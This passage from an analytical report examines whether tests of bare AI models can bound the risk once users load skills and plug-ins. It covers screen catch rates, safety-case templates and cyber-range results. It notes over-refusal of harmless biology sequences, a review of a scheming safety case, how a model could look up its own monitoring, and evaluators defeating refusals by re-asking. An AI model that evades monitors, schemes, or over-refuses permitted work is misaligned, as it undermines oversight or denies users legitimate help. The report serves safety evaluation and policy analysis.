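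*Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its more careful model, Safety Reasoner, in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays. If a check finishes late, OpenAI can still suspend the account, but the answer may already have reached the user. OpenAI also monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power. That monitoring is meant to detect agents acting against their instructions, so it may miss an agent that faithfully follows a harmful skill. Google DeepMind has also described its own screening.

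### Ten versions of the same skill

A screen's error rate looks different when a user has many similar skills to choose from. Suppose a screen catches 92% of harmful skills, the same share that the classifier of Jiang and colleagues caught in their labeled sample. If ten skills would serve the user equally well and the screen's errors are independent, the chance that it blocks all ten is

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%

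The user therefore has a 57% chance of finding at least one harmful skill that gets through. The screen would have to catch 99.5% of harmful skills to have a 95% chance of blocking all ten.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because skills on the same subject often resemble each other. Suppose a screen catches 99% of harmful skills on four-fifths of subjects and 64% on the rest, for an average of 92%. With ten harmful skills per subject, the chance of blocking all ten is 90% on the easy subjects and about 1% on the hard ones. The average across all subjects is 73%, compared with 43% if the screen had a 92% catch rate on every subject and its errors were independent. But on a fifth of subjects, at least one harmful skill almost always gets through. An overall catch rate is therefore a poor basis for a safety case about one particular threat.

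A second screen helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two screens each catch 92% and their errors are fully independent, together they would catch 99.4% and have a 94% chance of blocking all ten skills. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which is why combining them worked well. Adding a malware scanner to a misuse screen would help little here, because the scanner detects something different.

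### The cost of false alarms

Stricter screens also block more legitimate work, and they affect some users more than others. If one query in 100 were about biology and every refusal fell on those queries, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology queries were refused. Cunningham and colleagues did not report a refusal rate for biologists, but they found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

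*BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on biological sequences, including some that encode toxins.

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

If a laboratory submitted 1,000 sequences, ten of them toxins, Sonnet 5 would refuse about eight toxins and 372 harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 would also refuse about eight toxins but only 65 harmless sequences, so a model can reduce false alarms without missing many more toxins. A refusal doesn't prove that the model recognized the sequence, since it may have refused because of the general subject.

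Security workers face similar problems because their tools resemble attacks. Yang and colleagues found that the most common cause of false alarms across the detectors they studied was access to passwords, settings or other local data, which accounted for 36% of the findings they analyzed. The skill was often only logging in to its own service.

A provider can reduce these problems by verifying professionals and giving them wider access, as with the restricted knowledge bases described earlier. Without such access, some researchers will probably switch to models with weaker screening or none.

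### Models that users run themselves

A provider can screen requests only if they pass through its computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the model reads their skill files and documents there, and the developer receives neither the request nor the answer. The developer could publish a classifier with the weights, but the user can run the model without it.

Good screens are available to people who want them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight classifier, built similarly to Anthropic's, that labels text as safe or unsafe and names the type of harm. A hospital that runs its own model could use it to check what staff upload. A company that hosts open-weight models could also screen its customers' traffic, but customers who dislike this can switch hosts or buy hardware and run the model themselves.

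Marketplaces still scan the skills that these users download from them, but not files that users write themselves or get from someone else. The model's refusals remain until someone fine-tunes them away, as OpenAI did in its own tests of gpt-oss. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to assume that some users will load whatever files they like without screening, and test the model accordingly.

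## Whether tests of the bare model can bound the whole system

A developer that can't control which add-ons users load can still argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous with any of them. The evidence usually comes from tests run without the add-ons users will later choose. How well those tests support the argument depends on the assumptions behind each step.

### The steps of an inability argument

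In Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattack risk, the developer names a harm and works out what capability someone would need to cause it. Evaluators then choose proxy tasks that require the same capability, get the model's best performance on them, and compare the score with a threshold. Clymer and colleagues also ask for a margin of safety between what the model can do and what would be dangerous. An add-on can interfere with any of these steps.

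| Step | In the cyber template | How an add-on could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A technical non-expert attacks critical infrastructure | A plug-in opens a route to harm that the developer never listed |
| Required capability | Finding or exploiting flaws as well as a cybersecurity apprentice | A tool finds the flaws, so the model only has to exploit them |
| Proxy tasks | Capture-the-flag exercises | A skill helps more with real systems than with the exercises |
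| Elicitation | Better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning | A user has expert instructions that the evaluators lacked |
| Threshold | An apprentice's score on the exercises | A skill helps with the one task that matters, and the average hides it |
| Margin | A threshold set conservatively low | The gain from the add-on exceeds the margin |

Goemans and colleagues also list reasons each claim might fail, which they call defeaters. Two of them come close to describing add-ons. Attackers may keep their improvements to a model secret, and a government may own a database of vulnerabilities that the evaluators never see. Goemans and colleagues discuss the database as material for fine-tuning, but an attacker could also load it as a knowledge base. For both problems they recommend thresholds conservative enough that a model could perform somewhat better in the real world than in tests without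 yet being dangerous. In their template, this margin has to cover whatever unknown add-ons contribute.

Clymer and colleagues also rely on the margin. They require the model to remain incapable even as people modify it during the deployment window, the period the safety case covers. They expect testers to miss the best scaffolding for any given task, so a developer has to either show a large margin or watch for better scaffolding. If that scaffolding makes the model dangerous, the developer has to withdraw it, which works only if nobody else has the weights.

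One proposal is to measure the margin by testing component steps and easier versions of the dangerous task. A score of zero on the full task is much less informative. In SkillsBench, for example, agents failed every run of four tasks without skills but passed more than half of the runs with skills.

### The claim that has to hold

Let M be the bare model, A the set of add-ons that users could load, and T the threshold. C(M + a) is the success rate of the model with add-on a. An inability argument needs

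C(M + a) < T for every a in A

A test of the bare model shows only that C(M) < T. If G(a) is the gain from an add-on, then C(M + a) = C(M) + G(a), and the developer also has to show that

G(a) < T − C(M) for every a in A

The bare-model test measures the right-hand side, which is the margin, but no test of M alone can measure the left-hand side, because it depends on the add-ons. The design of the model does not set a general limit on G(a) either, since Qiu and colleagues proved that a fixed transformer can compute any computable function with the right prompt.

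A bound on the whole system's capabilities has to account for combinations of add-ons, because two skills together can enable an agent to do things that neither enables alone. It also has to account for add-ons that people write after the tests, while the safety case still applies.

Taken literally, the claim is false for every model that can start a program, because A could contain a finished attack tool that works on its own. The harness described earlier, which Opus 4.8 wrote for a tiny model, solved every practice task without calling the model. Such a tool is equally dangerous with any model or none, so a developer can reasonably leave it out of A. The developer could also leave out add-ons that already reach the threshold with another public model, but would then be arguing partly about marginal risk, not just about what the system can do.

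Even with those exclusions, the developer needs a further premise about A. It could argue that the margin covers any gain, that A is closed and tested, or that screening keeps dangerous add-ons out.

### A margin that covers the gain

Suppose a model scores 22% on a set of proxy tasks and the threshold is 50%, which leaves a margin of 28 points. Among the 18 combinations of model and harness in SkillsBench, the largest average gain was 25.7 points, for GLM 5.1 in OpenHands. Adding that gives

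22 + 25.7 = 47.7%

and the model stays below the threshold. But skills might instead eliminate a share of the model's failures. The largest share was 38.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI, and applying it gives

22 + 0.387 × (100 − 22) ≈ 52.2%

which is above the threshold. The same experiment therefore supports opposite conclusions, and it doesn't show which calculation would suit a new set of tasks. Under the second one, the bare score would have to be below

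(50 − 38.7) / (1 − 0.387) ≈ 18.4%

whereas 24.3% would be low enough under the first.

A cautious developer would use the stricter calculation, but even that is probably too lenient, because both figures are averages over 87 harmless tasks. On the prefix caching task, skills raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%, eliminating about 94% of failures. Eliminating the same share of failures would raise the pass rate of the model in the example from 22% to about 96%. Gains that large may be rare on dangerous tasks, but the developer needs a reason to think that the relevant tasks don't have them.

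An average can also hide the gain that matters. If the set contains ten tasks and a skill raises one of them from 0% to 70%, the overall score rises only seven points, to 29%. The model still looks far from the threshold, but an attacker who needs only that task now succeeds most of the time. Goemans and colleagues list a related defeater, that combined scores may not represent the full breadth of what a model can do. Setting a threshold for each task would help detect such gains.

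Long projects can work in the developer's favour, because a skill that helps with one step adds little if the model is also weak at the others. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and the model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 5% of the time. It completes the attack in about 4% of attempts. A skill that raises its success rate on the weakest step to 70% raises the overall rate to about 57%. If the model instead succeeds at every step only 5% of the time, a skill that brings one step to a 70% success rate raises the overall rate from about 0.01% to about 0.2%, and an attacker would need good skills for the other two steps as well.

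Testing the component steps, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, would distinguish a model that fails at several unrelated steps from one that lacks a single piece of know-how. A margin is much more convincing in the first case.

### A closed set of tested add-ons

A company could instead allow only add-ons that it has tested. Suppose a bank's agent has 12 approved skills and can load up to three at a time, which makes 12 + 66 + 220 = 298 combinations. Running each combination 20 times would take 5,960 runs per proxy task, which is expensive but possible if software marks the results. If all 20 runs with one combination fail, the bank can be 95% confident that the combination's true success rate is below 14%, assuming the runs are independent.

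This can work for scripts and tools, because the bank controls which programs its agent can run. Text is much harder to control. If the agent has a chat box, a user can paste in any skill. If it can open web pages, anyone who runs a website can supply instructions. Even an approved skill may fetch text from a page that changes after the test.

The set is therefore closed only if the company controls everything that can enter the context. A narrow system that reads figures from a fixed form might come close, but a general-purpose assistant can't. Testing an assistant's approved plug-ins would put a bound on what outside programs can add, but the company would still need a separate argument about what text can add.

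Each new or updated skill also takes the system outside the tested set until someone tests it. A company with 12 skills can keep up with this testing, but a platform that accepts skills from public marketplaces can't.

### Screens that keep dangerous add-ons out

A developer could also concede that some add-ons would take the model past the threshold but argue that a screen blocks all of them. That can be a good argument, but it is a control argument rather than an inability argument, and it works only while the weights are secure.

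The screen also has to detect skills that raise capability, which often look legitimate. The screening tests described earlier mostly covered attacks on users or breaches of usage policies, so their catch rates don't measure how many capability-raising skills would get through.

An evaluator could measure this more directly with a harmless stand-in such as cheesemaking. The evaluator would collect skills that raise the model's score, write screening rules that forbid help with cheesemaking, and count how many of those skills the screen misses. General books on microbiology or temperature control would be important to include, because they may help a great deal without mentioning cheese.

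### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The boundaries of the system can be unclear even in a carefully written inability argument. In one published example, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The company reasoned that the model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that the model did not have both.

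*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people outside the company, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the safety case's clear structure, but could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also included scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also found it unclear how the tested system compared with the one employees would use, which might have more tools and context accumulated from earlier work.

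Accumulated context could matter a lot for situational awareness. A model that can't work out how its developer monitors it could still look this up if an internal knowledge base described the monitoring. A test without that knowledge base would measure only what the model can infer.

Barrett and colleagues considered the test results moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. They also wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the company was trying to improve many of the underlying abilities.

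The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and saw only public documents, so the company may have an unpublished definition of the system. They also could not tell whether the company used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research. Scheming differs from misuse because the model itself is the adversary, but the gap between a model on a test and a model with tools and context is the same in both.

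### How company frameworks treat later improvements

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds.

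Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They add that better scaffolding may require new safeguards even when the model hasn't changed. But most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. If a company promised to retest a model "as appropriate" after a major improvement in agent software, outsiders could not predict whether a popular new skill would count. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company might do more in practice than its framework requires.

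Some of these frameworks have since changed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This rule relied on a margin but did not define how large it had to be. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

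Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that developers of models with dangerous chemical or biological capabilities make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the products or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of misuse. The policy still allows an argument from inability only for sabotage by a misaligned model, where an early safety case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not committed to following them if other developers do not.

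OpenAI treats doubt about a model's limits as a reason to add protection. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers a model that can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. When OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra before release, it scaled up testing of its safeguards and security. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is right for add-ons too, because a developer that can't limit how much capability they might add can't rule out the Critical level either.

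Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the critical level, the level of capability that would concern it. As Barrett and colleagues describe the system, if one model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. The buffer is meant to cover progress between tests. To safely cover the gain from a good skill file as well, it would have to be large enough for both combined.

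The frameworks are harder to compare on elicitation. Goemans and colleagues give a fairly concrete standard for the most demanding cases. Evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain, and should follow public leaderboards to learn which enhancements work. An evaluator who followed that advice in 2026 would have good reason to test with expert-written skills. Anthropic, by contrast, writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, which allows testing with add-ons but doesn't require it.

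### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union addresses later changes more explicitly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

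The safety chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems. But under one of its opening principles, risk assessments should take account of the system architecture, other software around the model and the computing power available when people use it, as far as these are "reasonably foreseeable". Companies could dispute how this applies to skills. Skills are now so common that a provider can hardly call them unforeseeable in general, but it could not have foreseen the contents of each one. The sensible reading is probably that providers should test models with good examples of skills and leave a margin for better ones.

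Providers that sign the Code also agree to run simpler evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. The Code's examples of triggers include elapsed time, computing power, user access and affordances, a term that usually covers the tools and permissions a model has. A provider could choose the launch of a plug-in system as a trigger, although the Code does not mention that specifically. Signatories also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and monitor it after release.

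The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that this full assessment includes a safety margin for gaps and limitations in the evaluations. Testing a model without add-ons leaves such a gap, so the margin should then be wider.

Providers also review their whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. In the review, they consider how people will use the models over the following year. But add-ons can change a lot in a year, and a provider that relied on annual reviews alone could have missed most of the spread of skills across agent platforms.

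### What a safety argument should rest on

For a weak model, a wide margin may well be enough. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, from 2019, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Weak models also tend to make poor use of what people give them, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did in SkillsBench and the open-weight models did in the study by Fang and colleagues. A developer can check this with little effort by giving the model much better instructions than an ordinary user would. If the model still fails at most of the component steps, an unknown skill is unlikely to change the conclusion.

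The same reasoning does not apply to a filtered model, whose low score may come entirely from missing facts that a document can supply, as in the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues. Two models with the same bare score can therefore gain very different amounts from a document, and the one that looks safest because its developer removed the most knowledge may gain the most.

Others hold that only claims about whole systems are meaningful. The consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the model with its harness, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in cyber risk, but the evidence on skills and harnesses points the same way. Testing whole systems is difficult because a model can be part of countless systems, most of which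 don't exist when the developer has to decide whether to release it. The developer can test a few realistic systems and some deliberately strong ones, but not all of them.

Tests of the bare model are still useful within a system-level argument. They take few resources, are easy to repeat, and allow a fair comparison between models. If the bare model passes the threshold, no further work on add-ons is needed to show that the system can pass it too. A low score is not conclusive, because add-ons might still bring the system up to the threshold.

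A third view is that developers should base their safety arguments on safeguards instead of a model's inability to cause harm, which is largely what Anthropic and OpenAI now do for their strongest models. Safeguards can also cover skills that nobody has written yet, if they respond to what the agent is doing rather than to particular files. This is the most practical approach for capable models that a company keeps on its own servers.

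But safeguards have error rates too. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals. In addition to these refusals, OpenAI uses monitoring and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. A safety case would need to show how well these layers work together when a user has loaded a skill that makes a harmful task look routine.

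### The strongest models after December 2026

It is no longer possible to argue that the strongest models are unable to carry out cyberattacks. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which models practise attacks. Zero Energy, as the range is called, represents a company with strong security controls and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

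The models had access to the network and a computer with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. AISI gave them only the objective, which was to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the network's research section (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). They ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These agents had standard tools, so they were not bare models, but they succeeded without an expert's skill file.

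The range was easier to attack than a well-defended company because it had no human defenders, one of Windows' security features was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which is an important limit on what the results show about public use. But an inability argument has to hold even without safeguards, so it can't be defended by pointing out that they were off. Zorz also reports AISI's view that better scaffolding, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, so the test gives a lower bound on what the models can do.

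AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". However, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. Those failures can't support a general inability argument either, because a model that fails the hardest tasks may still manage easier ones. Goemans and colleagues base their inability argument on the easiest ways to cause serious harm, since a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

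The results also show how quickly an inability argument can become outdated. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Less than eight months later, two models could reliably break into a much harder network.

The effect of add-ons therefore matters most for weaker, filtered and open-weight models, where a claim of inability may still be plausible. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in mid-2026 the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance, and thinks its results are probably slight underestimates. If the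 four-to-seven-month gap also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

Safeguards offer little help with these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the evaluators got past the refusals by asking again a few times. More fundamentally, Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a condition for both control and trustworthiness arguments. A developer that publishes its weights cannot meet that condition, so its main remaining argument is inability.

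Publishing the weights also weakens two of the premises that could connect the bare model's score to the whole system's capability. The developer can't limit which add-ons people use, and users can remove any screen, so only the margin is left. A wide margin may be enough if the model is weak at everything. But if the model reads well and scores low because its developer filtered the training data, the developer has to measure the margin with the missing documents loaded.
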